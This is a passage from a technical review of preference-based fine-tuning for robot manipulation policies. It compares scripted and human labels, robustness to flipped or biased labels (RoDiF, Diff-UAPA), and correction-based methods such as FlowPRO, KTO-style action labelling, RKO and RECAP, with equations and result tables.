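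Reinforcement learning did far better but used far more data. Its 600,000 steps amount to at least 10,000 attempts in SimplerEnv, compared with 100 trajectories in the 50 preference pairs. If a program can evaluate every attempt and attempts are easy to run, there is little reason to reduce its evaluations to a few comparisons. Computed preferences make more sense when the robot can make only a few hundred attempts, as in PGPG's experiments.

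### What a program cannot judge

Scripted teachers and people often disagree. *Preference Transformer* (2023) measured how often they chose the same clip. In one of its examples, a simulated four-legged robot has to reach a goal in a maze. The person considered the robot's direction, but the scripted teacher did not and chose the wrong clip. Several existing methods also did better with scripted labels than with human ones on easy walking tasks, so an evaluation with scripted labels alone would have overstated how well they work for people. Such an evaluation can also understate performance. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), one baseline did much worse with scripted labels than with human ones.

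In PGPG, a clip's score depends only on the progress at its start and end, so two clips that start and finish at the same levels tie, even if the robot moved smoothly in one and shook the object in the other. Progress is also an unreliable measure when a task requires a temporary step back, such as taking out one part to make room for another. Luu and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and they also expect errors when something hides the objects from the camera.

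Taking the maximum over demonstrations adds to the problem. It is meant to accept every valid way of doing a task, so it accepts every style the demonstrators used. For the user in RAPL's trials who wanted the bag of chips held by its edge, PGPG could give full marks to a rollout that squeezed the middle if one of its reference demonstrations did the same. Someone could restrict the references to demonstrations the user likes, but choosing them would itself be a form of preference labelling. Luu and colleagues measured task success and compared their labels with the simulator's reward rather than with anyone's judgement, so they did not test for this problem.

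GRAPE's safety costs show that a program can represent some preferences about how a robot performs a task, but only those that someone can name in advance and compute from positions in the scene, such as keeping a gripper ten centimetres from an obstacle. Human comparisons are most useful for preferences that are hard to write down, such as whether a robot hands over a cup politely.

Experiments without human labels still relied on other human input. People teleoperated the demonstrations for Robomimic and LIBERO-10, and GRAPE's real-robot trials began with 320 demonstrations. The ManiSkill3 part of STARE-VLA comes closest to removing human input, since a motion planner produced its 100 demonstrations per task. However, the planner needs the exact positions of the objects, and both base models had already learned from human demonstrations. PGPG's smallest budget, five demonstrations per task,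 is sparse by most standards but still requires a capable operator.

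## Experiments with wrong or conflicting labels

People make labelling errors too, with different effects. Someone who presses the wrong button or stops paying attention makes random errors. Two people who want different things, perhaps speed and care, give conflicting labels although neither has made a mistake. A judge can also be biased and misjudge the same kind of behaviour every time, for instance because the camera angle hides how hard the gripper squeezes. Collecting more labels averages out random errors but doesn't resolve disagreements, and more labels from a biased judge reinforce the bias in what the robot learns.

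### Fifty labels and five thousand

At the start of DPO training, every pair has the same weight, and a flipped label pushes the policy in exactly the wrong direction. If a fraction $p$ of the labels is wrong at random, the average push shrinks to

$$(1-p) - p = 1 - 2p$$

of its clean size. At a flip rate of 30%, that is 40%. At 50% it is zero, the situation that Tang and colleagues created on purpose with a randomised-label control for PreferenceFlow.

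The larger the dataset, the less a particular set of labels typically differs from this average. With 50 pairs, the average signal typically falls between 27% and 53% of its clean size, and with 5,000 pairs, between 39% and 41%.

Even 27% still points the right way, but 50 labels rarely all concern the same question. Suppose the robot has to learn a separate preference for each of ten situations, such as approaching a glass or passing a person, and the labels are divided evenly among them. Each situation then has five labels, and the chance that most of them are wrong is 16%. The chance that this happens in at least one situation is 83%. With 500 labels per situation, most of the labels for a situation are almost never wrong.

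Ordinary DPO also gives wrong labels more weight relative to correct ones as training proceeds. Once the policy ranks similar pairs correctly by a gap of 2, a correct label has a weight of only 0.12, while a wrong one has a weight of 0.88. With 30% of labels wrong, the gradients from correct and wrong labels cancel at a gap of $\log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$, and above that the wrong labels shrink the gap. Dropping near-ties, as Luu and colleagues do with PGPG's discard threshold, removes the pairs that a judge is most likely to get wrong, but a set of 50 has few pairs to spare.

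### RoDiF's conservative cut

*RoDiF*, which Vatsa, Xie and Jin published in February 2026, changes the DPO loss so that a diffusion policy can learn from partly wrong labels. It first needs a probability for each action. DPPO treats every denoising step as a separate decision, whereas RoDiF treats the whole denoising chain as one. The state consists of the observation $s$ and the initial noise $a^K$, and the decision consists of all the later samples down to the finished chunk $a^0$. The robot then moves, and the next decision starts from a new observation and fresh noise. The probability of a decision is a product of bell curves:

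$$\pi_\theta(a^{K-1},\dots,a^0 \mid a^K,s) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} p_\theta(a^{k-1}\mid a^k,s)$$

This avoids using prediction error as a substitute for probability. As with D3PO, though, human corrections don't fit the method because they have no intermediate samples.

Let $\Delta$ be the DPO implicit reward of the preferred action minus that of the rejected action. A positive $\Delta$ means that the policy agrees with the label. If every label were treated as certain, each one would rule out all network weights that make $\Delta$ negative. Training would then be a search for weights that no label rules out, and a single wrong label would permanently exclude the right policy.

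The conservative version counts how many labels each setting satisfies and keeps every setting that satisfies at least a fraction $1-\gamma$ of them. If one of three labels is wrong, the right setting satisfies the other two, so the method keeps it if $\gamma$ is one third. In general, the method keeps the right setting whenever $\gamma$ is at least the true error rate.

Hard counts have no gradient, so RoDiF replaces each with a soft vote $S(\Delta)$ between 0 and 1. For $M$ pairs of rollouts with $T$ steps each, and leaving out two scaling constants close or equal to 1, the loss is

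$$L = -\log S\left(\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{t=1}^{T} S(\Delta_{i,t}) - (1-\gamma)MT\right)$$

A short calculation shows why soft votes resist random flips. Since $S(-\Delta) = 1 - S(\Delta)$, the average vote at a flip rate of $p$ is

$$(1-p)\,S(\Delta) + p\,(1-S(\Delta)) = p + (1-2p)\,S(\Delta)$$

As long as $p$ is below one half, the policy that wins the most votes with noisy labels is on average the one that would win the most with clean labels. The errors weaken the signal but don't bring the gap back to 0.85. A pair also has less influence when the policy strongly ranks it against its label. At a gap of −5, the slope of the vote is 0.007, while DPO would give that pair a weight of 0.99. RoDiF therefore gives little weight to wrong labels that the policy strongly contradicts, but also to correct ones. It also can't recover missing information. If three of the five labels about glasses are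 wrong, the votes favour the wrong behaviour.

The setting $\gamma$ also determines when training stops. An untrained policy gives every comparison a vote of 0.5. With $\gamma = 0.45$, the loss flattens out once the average vote reaches 0.55, so the policy changes modestly and then stops. With $\gamma = 0.8$, the untrained policy is already past the threshold. This probably explains why that setting worked badly in a test with 20% wrong labels, although Vatsa and colleagues attribute the result to discarding valid trajectories.

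### Results with up to 30% of pairs flipped

The experiments used five simulated tasks from D3IL, a benchmark whose human demonstrations show several ways of doing each task. The base policies were a convolutional network for Avoid and Pushing, a transformer for Sorting and Stacking, and a small network that outputs one action at a time for Aligning. The researchers chose a preferred behaviour for each task and collected "winner" rollouts that showed it and "loser" rollouts that did not. They paired every winner with every loser, then used a program to flip the labels on a random share of the pairs, so the label noise was synthetic.

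The table gives the share of rollouts that showed the preferred behaviour.

| Task | Preferred behaviour | Winners and losers | Before | No flips | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Pass obstacles on the left | 20 and 20 | 20% | 88% | 86% | 84% |
| Pushing | A chosen block and target | 30 and 30 | 20% | 68% | 75% | 66% |
| Sorting | Red block before blue | 50 and 50 | 23% | 38% | 34% | 33% |
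| Aligning | Push the box from inside | 40 and 40 | 82% | 90% | 89% | 86% |
| Stacking | A chosen order of colours | 31 and 65 | 26% | 52% | 43% | 41% |

Flipping the labels on 30% of the pairs had little effect on four tasks but caused a drop of 11 percentage points on Stacking. Task success also changed little. On Pushing, it was 58% before training and 54% after training with 30% of the labels flipped. The Aligning policy succeeded in only 5% to 12% of rollouts. Aligning and Stacking had only 20 test rollouts per evaluation, so small differences on those tasks are not meaningful.

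With clean labels, ordinary DPO on the same denoising chains did about as well as RoDiF, but it fell behind as the share of pairs with flipped labels grew. Vatsa and colleagues also compared three preference losses from language-model research, apparently on Avoid alone. With 30% of the labels flipped, CPO, which adds imitation of the preferred actions, reached the preferred behaviour in 71% of rollouts. IPO, designed to reduce overfitting, reached 58%, and SimPO, which has no reference policy and uses a fixed margin, reached 21%. CPO had scored 69% with clean labels, so the noise did not lower its score, but it changed the policy less to begin with. IPO and SimPO both did better with 30% flipped than with 20%, which suggests large variation between runs.

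These flips do much less damage than human mistakes would at the same rate. On Avoid, 20 winners and 20 losers make 400 pairs, and each winner appears in 20 of them. If a program flips 30% of the pairs at random, a typical winner still wins 14 of its 20 comparisons, and the chance that it loses most of them is about 2%. A person sorting the same rollouts would make only 40 judgements, and one misplaced rollout would spoil every pair that contains it. The pairing also affects the paper's most striking claim about sparse feedback, 76% alignment on Pushing from "10 winner-loser pairs". The accompanying figure describes 10 winners and 10 losers, which would make 100 pairs under the same scheme.

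On Avoid and Pushing, the researchers also set $\gamma$ according to the noise they had injected, using 0.3 for 20% noise and 0.4 for 30%, but a real user would not know the noise rate. The other three tasks are a fairer test because $\gamma$ stayed at 0.45 throughout. A user could estimate the rate by showing a judge some pairs twice. If each answer is independently wrong with probability $p$, the two answers differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is 42% when $p$ is 30%. But repeating 20 comparisons would use much of a budget of 50.

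### How consistently people judge robots

Judges agree closely when they share written criteria. In *Eval-Actions* (Liu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), ten experts scored videos of real robots from 1 to 10 on completion, smoothness, visible collisions and efficiency. Each expert's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.91 with those of the others. The experts knew whether each attempt had succeeded, and the videos included failures, which makes similar rankings easier to reach. But *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025) found strong agreement among successes alone. Two engineers graded 908 successful runs as high, medium or low quality, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.85, where 1 is perfect.

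People agree far less when they aren't told what to value. For *InterSocialBench*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people what a companion robot should do in written household scenarios, with about ten options in each. On average, the most popular option received 51.5% of the choices. In one scenario, the robot's battery was low and it had a task in 25 minutes. Twelve of 17 people thought it appropriate for the robot to keep someone quiet company, but only one made that their first choice, and most preferred that it recharge.

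Each participant also answered one scenario twice. Of the 99 with usable answers, 43 made the same first choice again and 56 (57%) changed it. Random guessing would have produced about ten matches, so the answers were not arbitrary, but some of the apparent disagreement between people may come from individuals changing their answers. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a single repeated question cannot distinguish inattention from a real change of preference. The 57% is also not an error rate for preference labels, because repeating a choice among ten options is harder than repeating a choice between two rollouts.

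*RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) tries to separate noise from preference by giving all participants the same 20 scenarios and giving more weight to those who answer consistently. This helps against careless answers but not against systematic bias, because a biased participant can also be consistent.

### Labels from people who disagree

RoDiF trains one policy to satisfy most of the labels. If 70% of users want the robot to pass on the left and 30% on the right, RoDiF treats the minority's labels as errors.

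*Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment for Diffusion Policies* (Miao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) addresses conflicting labels more directly. Its method, Diff-UAPA, updates a diffusion policy repeatedly as preferences arrive from different groups of users. It assumes, as CPL does, that people judge by regret, and trains the policy without a reward model. To keep one group's inconsistent labels from having too much influence, it adds a Beta prior, a probability distribution over how likely a behaviour is to win a comparison.

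Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) explain such a prior as a count of votes in *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations*, which shares two authors with Diff-UAPA. The prior's two parameters are the numbers of votes for and against a trajectory. Three votes for and one against give an expected 75% chance of winning, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. Thirty for and ten against give the same 75%, but the standard deviation falls to 7 points.

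In the reward-model method, the prior works like extra wins and losses against an average trajectory. Without it, a trajectory that has won its only comparison would receive an infinite reward, because a higher score always makes that label more likely. With one extra win and one extra loss, a single win over an average trajectory gives a reward of $\log 2 = 0.69$, and ten wins give $\log 11 = 2.4$. A behaviour with little evidence in its favour therefore changes the result only slightly.

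Miao and colleagues report robust alignment in simulation and on real robots under "diverse human preference configurations", a phrase that could describe labels from either people or simulated users. The method is designed to limit the effect of conflicts between groups rather than to satisfy each group. For example, if ten votes favour passing on the left and ten favour passing on the right, the vote is tied and provides no basis for changing the robot's behaviour.

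Keeping several policies avoids that compromise. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) divides users into a fixed number of groups and trains one policy for each. Every user marks a few short clips as good or bad. The method assigns each user to the reward model that best explains their labels, retrains each reward model on the labels of its new group, and repeats. Users outside a group keep a small weight in its training so that the reward model for a small group doesn't overfit. The method then uses each reward model to train a policy by reinforcement learning on recorded data.

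Across four simulated walking and running tasks with sparse labels and injected noise, training one policy for each group of similar users served users better than one shared policy or a separate policy for each user. Pooling similar users' labels averages out their random errors, and the manufacturer has only a few policies to validate, which matters for regulated devices such as medical exoskeletons. But the method runs the full preference-based pipeline once per group, and it needs enough users to identify the groups.

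### Systematic bias

Suppose 30% of the pairs involve contact with an object, and the judge gets all of those wrong because the camera doesn't show the force. The error rate is the same as in the RoDiF tests with 30% of the pairs flipped, but the average signal is fully correct on 70% of the pairs and fully reversed on the rest. RoDiF's guarantee still holds, since the right policy satisfies 70% of the labels and the cut doesn't remove it. But a policy that shares the judge's bias satisfies all the labels, so it scores better under the loss.

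Counting votes doesn't help either, because more labels from the same judge increase confidence in the wrong answer. Grouping users would treat the bias as a preference and put the judge with others who share it. Detecting the bias requires information beyond that judge's labels, such as readings from a force sensor or labels from a second judge with a better view.

Whether a labeler's consistent preference is an error depends on who will use the robot. In RAPL's hardware trials, the user who ranked the rollouts wanted the bag of chips held by its edge, so a robot that learned to do this was correct. If an engineer with the same preference labels rollouts for a robot that will work in other people's kitchens, the robot may learn to handle everything by the edge, whether or not those people want it to.

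## Robot trials in which corrections retrain the policy

When a person takes over a failing robot, the recording contains both the correction and the mistake that prompted it. DAgger and its human-gated version train only on the correction. In several recent trials on real robots, the policy was also trained to avoid the mistake. This is harder than copying a correction, because a movement is only bad compared with a better one in the same situation. The recording usually lacks that better movement, because the person takes over in a different state from the one where the robot went wrong.

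### Rewinding to the start of a mistake

In FlowPRO, Wu and colleagues deal with this by taking the robot back to the state in which it went wrong. Each correction has four steps:

1. The operator watches a rollout and stops it when the robot is about to fail.
2. The robot retraces its movements to a point just before the mistake began. The operator chooses how far back to go, and the system saves the stretch that the robot has just undone as the bad trajectory.
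3. A virtual-reality headset shows the operator the camera image from that earlier moment, and the operator puts the objects back to match it.
4. The operator steers the arms through the right continuation, which the system saves as the good trajectory.

The two trajectories start from the same state, so they differ only in what the robot and the person did next. The method works only if someone can restore the scene. A person can put a tipped container back, but spilled coffee and crumpled cardboard are much harder to undo. The FlowPRO tasks use containers, pens, a USB plug and a fabric pencil case, which a failed attempt usually doesn't damage.

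### From one correction to a hundred training pairs

The two trajectories share only their first state, so each later state has either a good or a bad action chunk, but not both. The FlowPRO loss requires both at every state it trains on, so a program interpolates the missing one.

At a state on the bad trajectory, the bad chunk is simply what the robot did over the next 50 steps, which is one second of movement. To construct a good chunk, the program first looks for the closest point on the good trajectory, using the distance

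$$d = \|p-p'\| + 0.5\,\vartheta + 0.2\,|g-g'|$$

where $p$ and $p'$ are the gripper positions at the two points, $\vartheta$ is the angle between the gripper's orientations, and $g$ and $g'$ measure how far it is open, from 0 to 1. The program takes the next 50 steps of the person's movement from that closest point. It then replaces the first 35 with a smooth curve that starts where the robot actually was and joins the person's path at the 35th step. The last 15 steps stay as the person performed them. The curve arrives in the direction the person was moving, but it ignores the direction the robot was moving in, since that may lead to the failure.

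States on the good trajectory and in the original demonstrations have no bad chunk, so the good chunk fills both the good and bad roles, and the policy mainly learns to imitate it.

The program uses only states at least 50 steps before the end of the bad trajectory, because a full second of bad movement must follow each one. A three-second rewind therefore gives about 100 contrasting pairs, and a rewind of less than a second gives none. The rule also keeps the constructed movements from starting right next to an obstacle the robot was about to hit.

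The distance in this procedure covers only the grippers, not the objects, which is a weakness. If the robot has pushed a container aside, the closest point on the good trajectory may be one where the gripper is in the same place but the container is still upright, and the constructed chunk may then be useless. Wu and colleagues discuss a different risk, that the curve could pass through an obstacle. They argue that it stays in a narrow region between the two trajectories, and they saw no failed rollouts they could attribute to interpolation.

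Corrections are also much rarer than demonstrations, so FlowPRO sets the share of each training batch that comes from each source. In the first round, 80% of every batch comes from the new corrections and 20% from the demonstrations. In later rounds, 70% comes from the newest corrections, 15% from earlier ones and 15% from the demonstrations. Each round has 25,000 training steps with 20 examples each, and the first round on the packing task used 40 corrections and 773 demonstrations. Each correction therefore supplied about 10,000 examples, while each demonstration supplied about 130.

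### Results on four two-armed tasks

The trials used a two-armed robot on four tasks. In the packing task, the robot inserts two cosmetic containers into tight slots. In the other three, it caps a pen in mid-air, plugs a small USB lamp into a power strip that its other arm is holding, or unzips a pencil case, puts a pen in it and zips it up again. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned two base policies, $\pi_0$ and its successor $\pi_{0.5}$, on demonstrations of each task and then ran three rounds of corrections.

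| Human input | Packing | Pen cap | USB plug | Pencil case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 773 | 298 | 389 | 300 |
| Corrections in round 1 | 40 | 89 | 30 | 63 |
| Corrections in round 2 | 30 | 42 | 30 | 43 |
| Corrections in round 3 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| All corrections | 100 | 161 | 90 | 136 |

The next table shows the success rates after the third round, with $\pi_0$ before the slash and $\pi_{0.5}$ after it. Each rate is an average over three training runs with 100 rollouts each.

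| Training method | Packing | Pen cap | USB plug | Pencil case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | 88% / 86% | 83% / 86% | 80% / 82% | 83% / 85% |
| DAgger with FlowPRO's batch mixing | 90% / 93% | 89% / 92% | 85% / 89% | 89% / 87% |
| TPO | 92% / 95% | 94% / 93% | 87% / 91% | 88% / 90% |
| Good and bad labels as an input | 94% / 92% | 91% / 94% | 90% / 93% | 90% / 88% |
| FlowPRO | 99% / 99% | 98% / 99% | 92% / 95% | 93% / 93% |

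TPO is GRAPE's whole-trajectory method, used here with FlowPRO's loss. The row below it is a simplified version of Physical Intelligence's $\pi^*_{0.6}$ policy, without the value function the original depends on.

FlowPRO came first in all eight comparisons, and its policies were the fastest. With $\pi_{0.5}$, packing took 17 seconds, compared with 30 for DAgger, and the pencil case took 38 seconds, compared with 57. Some of the leads are small, such as 92% against 90% on the USB plug, but FlowPRO's advantage over each of the other methods is too large to be chance when the results are pooled over all tasks and both base policies. The three training runs differed in their initial parameters and the order of the data, so the spread between them does not measure how much the results would change with another operator's corrections.

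Ninety to 161 corrections per task is a small number, but it leaves out much of the operator's work, and Wu and colleagues do not report how long the corrections took. If the operator steps in only when an attempt is going to fail and does not pick difficult starting positions, each correction requires more watching as the policy improves. After one round, the packing policy succeeded in 94% of attempts from familiar starting positions, so collecting the next 30 corrections would mean watching about 500 attempts. At 20 seconds each, that is almost three hours, not counting the time to reset scenes.

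The operators rated the system on a five-point scale. In about 80% or more of the answers, they agreed that it was physically effortless, easy to learn and quick to respond, and that they would use it again. They agreed that resetting between attempts was quick in only about 56% of the answers. All the raters had collected data for the project, so their answers are weak evidence of how an untrained user would find the system.

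### How much the mistakes contribute

Averaged over the eight combinations of task and base policy, DAgger failed in 16% of attempts, DAgger with FlowPRO's batch mixing in 11%, and FlowPRO in 4%. The batch mixing, which shows the policy its newest corrections more often, therefore accounts for about 5 of the 12 percentage points between DAgger and FlowPRO, without any negative examples. Anyone comparing a new preference loss only with ordinary DAgger would mistakenly attribute this gain to the loss as well.

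The other 7 points may not all come from the mistakes either. Wu and colleagues write that their DAgger versions discard the bad trajectories. If these versions also discard the constructed movements from the bad trajectory back to the good one, FlowPRO also had more examples of how to recover. But their formula for the training data appears to keep these movements.

Wu and colleagues avoided this problem in an experiment on the packing task by changing only the loss. They trained for one round with different combinations of FlowPRO's contrast, regulariser and imitation term, then tested each policy 100 times from familiar starting positions and 100 times with the objects in areas that no demonstration had covered.

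| Loss | Contrast | Regulariser | Imitation | Familiar positions | Unfamiliar positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full loss | Yes | Yes | Yes | 94% | 91% |
| Without imitation | Yes | Yes | No | 88% | 81% |
| Imitation only | No | No | Yes | 90% | 75% |
| DPO plus imitation | Yes | No | Yes | 87% | 70% |
| Plain DPO | Yes | No | No | 13% | 5% |

From familiar positions, the policy trained with the full loss succeeded in only four more attempts per 100 than the one trained by imitation, a difference that could be due to chance. From unfamiliar positions, it succeeded in 16 more, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. Wu and colleagues explain that a policy trained by imitation learns what to copy but not which nearby movements fail. This would matter most where the policy has no demonstration to follow and is more likely to drift into a failure.

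Without the regulariser, DPO plus imitation did no better than imitation alone from either set of positions, so the negative examples did not help. The imitation term kept the implicit reward of the good chunks high, but nothing stopped the reward of the bad chunks from falling without limit, and the resulting changes to the network made other movements worse.

No version in the experiment combined imitation with the regulariser but left out the contrast. The regulariser keeps the policy close to one trained on 773 demonstrations, which could help at unfamiliar positions even if the policy never trained on a mistake. Some of the 16 points may therefore come from the regulariser.

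It is also uncertain how far the results carry over to other robots. All of the trials used one two-armed platform, with the objects in marked areas and only small random shifts, and both base policies come from the same family. The experiment on the loss covers only one task. The method also relies on the operator to judge when a failure is coming and where it began. An operator who stops the robot late or rewinds too little gives the program worse pairs or none.

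### Labelling actions without rewinding

By contrast, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization* that it is impractical to collect a good and a bad action from the same state, because a robot's effects on its surroundings are often irreversible. Their method, action preference optimisation, labels each action separately. The operator takes over from the robot partway through the task and finishes it. A program then marks the robot's last ten actions before the takeover as undesirable and all other actions as desirable, including the robot's earlier ones.

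The loss comes from Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), a method for language models that needs only good or bad labels instead of pairs. Let $r$ be the log-probability of an action under the current policy minus its log-probability under the reference policy, and let $z_0$ be the KL divergence between the two policies. Training maximises

$$\lambda_D\,S(r - z_0)\ \text{ for a desirable action,}\qquad \lambda_U\,S(z_0 - r)\ \text{ for an undesirable one,}$$

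where $S$ is the logistic function from the DPO loss. The policy's average drift $z_0$ takes the place of the missing partner. A desirable action has to become more likely by more than the policy has drifted in general, and an undesirable one has to stay below that level.

The two weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ correct for a peculiarity of the base policy. Each action token of OpenVLA, which Xia and colleagues used for most of their experiments, stands for a small interval in the range of a movement. Picking the neighbouring interval is almost right physically, but an ordinary loss treats it as just as wrong as the opposite end of the range. Xia and colleagues therefore measure the physical distance between the predicted and the recorded action, express it as a share $w$ of the total over the batch, and set

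$$\lambda_D = 1 - e^{-\beta_D w},\qquad \lambda_U = e^{-\beta_U w}$$

with adjustable constants $\beta_D$ and $\beta_U$. A desirable action counts for more if the policy is still far from it, and an undesirable action counts for more if the policy would still do nearly the same thing.

In the real-robot trial, an arm had to fit a square piece onto an upright stick. The base policy had learned from 100 demonstrations, and the operator added only 20 rollouts with interventions. Action preference optimisation raised the success rate from 65% to 85%, while DAgger left it at 65% and TPO raised it to 75%. Each method had 20 attempts, so the rise to 85% amounts to four more successes, which could easily be luck. The evidence is much more convincing when it includes Xia and colleagues' tests with the stick moved, with a different tablecloth and with a stick of another colour. Over all four conditions,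 the base policy succeeded in 25 of 80 attempts, DAgger in 22, and action preference optimisation in 45.

The gains in simulation were smaller. With 50 intervention rollouts for each of four tasks, average success rose from 40.5% to 48%. KTO without the special weights reached 43.5%, DAgger 39%, and plain DPO 37%. Xia and colleagues created the bad actions for DPO by adding random noise to the policy's own predictions. They suspect that such actions teach the policy little because they do not resemble its real errors. FlowPRO does the reverse, using real bad chunks and constructed good ones.

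Xia and colleagues recorded their demonstrations at 20 actions per second, so ten actions last about half a second. A fixed window spares the operator from identifying when the mistake began, but it will often cover the wrong actions. If the robot grips a part badly and drops it three seconds later, the bad grip falls outside the window, and the program labels it desirable.

Xia and colleagues tested only policies that output actions as tokens, namely OpenVLA and $\pi_0$-FAST, a version of $\pi_0$ that generates tokens instead of using flow matching. They leave diffusion policies to future work; these would need a substitute for the log-probabilities in $r$.

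### Demonstrating a preferred style

Sometimes a robot completes its task in a way that its user dislikes. Moletta, Welle and Kragic studied this problem with clothes-folding robots in *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation* (2026). A folding style is hard to describe in words, so the user demonstrates it. The negative examples are demonstrations of a style the user does not want, and they take no extra work if somebody has already recorded them for another purpose.

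The study covered three types of garment with three folding styles each. In every test, one style was preferred, another was dispreferred, and 100 demonstrations of the third were used to train a reference diffusion policy. The feedback consisted of 60 demonstrations of the preferred style and 60 of the dispreferred one. Of the preferred demonstrations, 40 were complete recordings. People collected the other 20 by taking over from a policy trained on those 40 while it ran. A demonstration lasted 24 to 29 seconds on average, so 60 of them take less than half an hour of steering, not counting the time to lay out the garment again.

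Moletta and colleagues compared imitation of the preferred demonstrations with DPO, KTO and two losses that take account of how similar the camera images are:

- RPO compares each preferred example with every dispreferred one in the batch and gives more weight to those with similar images.
- RKO, their own method, adds similarity weights to KTO. An example counts for more if the garment looks much as it does in examples of the other style, since that is where the policy has to learn to choose differently.

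Moletta and colleagues did ten runs for each garment and style, and scored each run by the share of grasps and placements that matched the preferred style. Averaged over the nine settings, imitation scored 0.56, DPO 0.55, RPO 0.61, KTO 0.66 and RKO 0.69. RKO beat imitation in every setting. DPO did no better than imitation on average and much worse on one of the sleeve-folding styles, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that preference methods consistently outperform imitation.

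Scores varied widely between runs, so an average over ten runs is uncertain by roughly 0.1. The difference between RKO and KTO is therefore too small to show which is better, and even RKO's lead over imitation is only moderately certain. When Moletta and colleagues counted any score of at least 0.75 as a success, they estimated an 87% probability that RKO is better than imitation on trousers and 70% on sleeves.

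Moletta and colleagues varied the number of preferred demonstrations from 20 to 95 for one style of folding trousers and one of folding sleeves. The result most relevant to sparse feedback is that RKO performed worst of all the methods with 20 demonstrations on trousers. The robot often got into positions that were not in its training data, and the researchers suspect that so few examples of either style confused it. With more demonstrations, RKO overtook imitation again.

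The comparison with imitation is also uneven. The preference methods started from the reference policy, which had already learned to fold the same type of garment from 100 demonstrations, while the imitation policies started from a model trained on a different folding task. Counting dispreferred examples, the preference methods had 160 more demonstrations of the garment in question. Continuing imitation training from the same reference policy would have been a fairer test. Without it, we can't tell whether RKO gained from its negative examples or just from a better starting policy.

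### Scoring every action with a learned value function

The labels in these studies apply to whole stretches of behaviour, although a failed attempt can contain many good movements. "$\pi^*_{0.6}$: a VLA That Learns From Experience" (Amin, Aniceto et al., 2025) uses a network to identify which movements helped. Its procedure, RECAP ("RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies"), trains the policy $\pi^*_{0.6}$ on demonstrations, rollouts that the robot completed alone, and rollouts in which an expert took over.

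People first label each rollout as a success or a failure. A value function, a network that looks at the camera images and the instruction, then learns to predict how many steps remain until the robot succeeds. Each step costs 1, and a failure adds a large penalty. The value $V(s)$ is therefore the negative number of steps that the robot still needs, or a very low number if it is likely to fail. The advantage of an action compares the prediction before it with the prediction 50 steps, or one second, later:

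$$A(s_t,a_t) = V(s_{t+50}) - V(s_t) - 50$$

Suppose the value function predicts 400 more steps. If it predicts 320 more after the robot has taken another 50, the robot is 30 steps ahead of the first prediction, and the advantage is $-320 + 400 - 50 = 30$. If it predicts 380 instead, the robot is 30 steps behind. An operator may not notice such a hesitation, let alone intervene.

RECAP turns the advantage into a yes-or-no label. During fine-tuning, it usually sets the threshold so that about 40% of the rollout data counts as positive. Human corrections always count as positive, whatever the value function predicts. The policy then trains on all the data with its usual imitation loss, but with the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" in its input. This lets it learn from bad movements too, as examples of the negative label. After training, the robot always runs with the positive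 label.

This avoids the log-probabilities that make preference losses awkward for flow matching. By Bayes' rule, the chance that action $a$ earns a positive label is proportional to $\pi(a \mid s, \text{positive})/\pi(a \mid s)$. A policy that favours such actions can therefore take the form

$$\hat\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi(a \mid s)\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s,\text{positive})}{\pi(a \mid s)}\right)^{\kappa}$$

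where $\kappa$ sets how strongly it favours them. At $\kappa = 1$, the formula reduces to the policy with the positive label, and no further calculation is necessary.

For example, suppose the robot grasped a shirt slowly in 80 of 100 similar situations and quickly in the other 20. All the quick grasps received a positive label, but only 20 of the slow ones did. Half of the 40 positive examples are quick grasps, so the policy grasps quickly 50% of the time when given the positive label, instead of 20%. At $\kappa = 2$, the share of quick grasps rises to 80%.

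To use a $\kappa$ above 1, the policy has to make two predictions at every step of the flow, one with the label and one without. RECAP removes the label from 30% of the training examples so that the policy learns both. The robot then follows the velocity

$$v = v_\theta(x_t,t,s) + \kappa\left[v_\theta(x_t,t,s,\text{positive}) - v_\theta(x_t,t,s)\right]$$

This is classifier-free guidance. Amin and colleagues found that a high $\kappa$ pushes actions to the edge of what the policy has learned and makes the movements too aggressive. They mostly rely on the threshold instead and keep $\kappa$ between 1.5 and 2.5 when they use guidance.

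The tasks and data collection were both longer and more varied than FlowPRO's. The table combines all rounds. Throughput is the number of successful attempts per hour, so it rises if the robot fails less often or works faster.

| Task | Rollouts without help | Rollouts with corrections | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | 600 | 0 | Throughput up 50% |
| Fold varied laundry | 450 | 287 | Throughput more than doubled |
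| Assemble boxes | 1,200 | 720 | Throughput about doubled |
| Make espresso | 414 | 429 | Throughput more than doubled |
| Fold a T-shirt with the collar up | About 1,000 | 658 | 97% success |

The failure rate also fell by about half on the varied laundry and espresso tasks. Success reached 90% or more on every task except the varied laundry. In one demonstration, the robot made espresso for 13 hours. Amin and colleagues present the collar result as evidence that the method can remove a specific fault without any corrections, but their appendix lists 658 correction episodes for that experiment.

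None of these budgets is sparse. People also demonstrated each task beforehand, reset the scenes, and judged the outcome of every rollout on several criteria. The policy and the value function had both trained on tens of thousands of hours of earlier demonstrations. The 843 espresso attempts took up to 47 hours of robot time, if none ran past the 200-second limit.

FlowPRO outperformed a simplified version of RECAP by 2 to 7 percentage points, which shows that a contrastive loss can use matched trajectories better than a label in the input can. The trials do not show which complete method is better for a given amount of an operator's time, because the simplified version differed from RECAP in two ways. It labelled every state on a good trajectory as positive and every state on a bad one as negative, so it could not identify good movements within a failed attempt. It also lacked the separate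 set of unaided rollouts that provided about half or more of RECAP's new data on every task.

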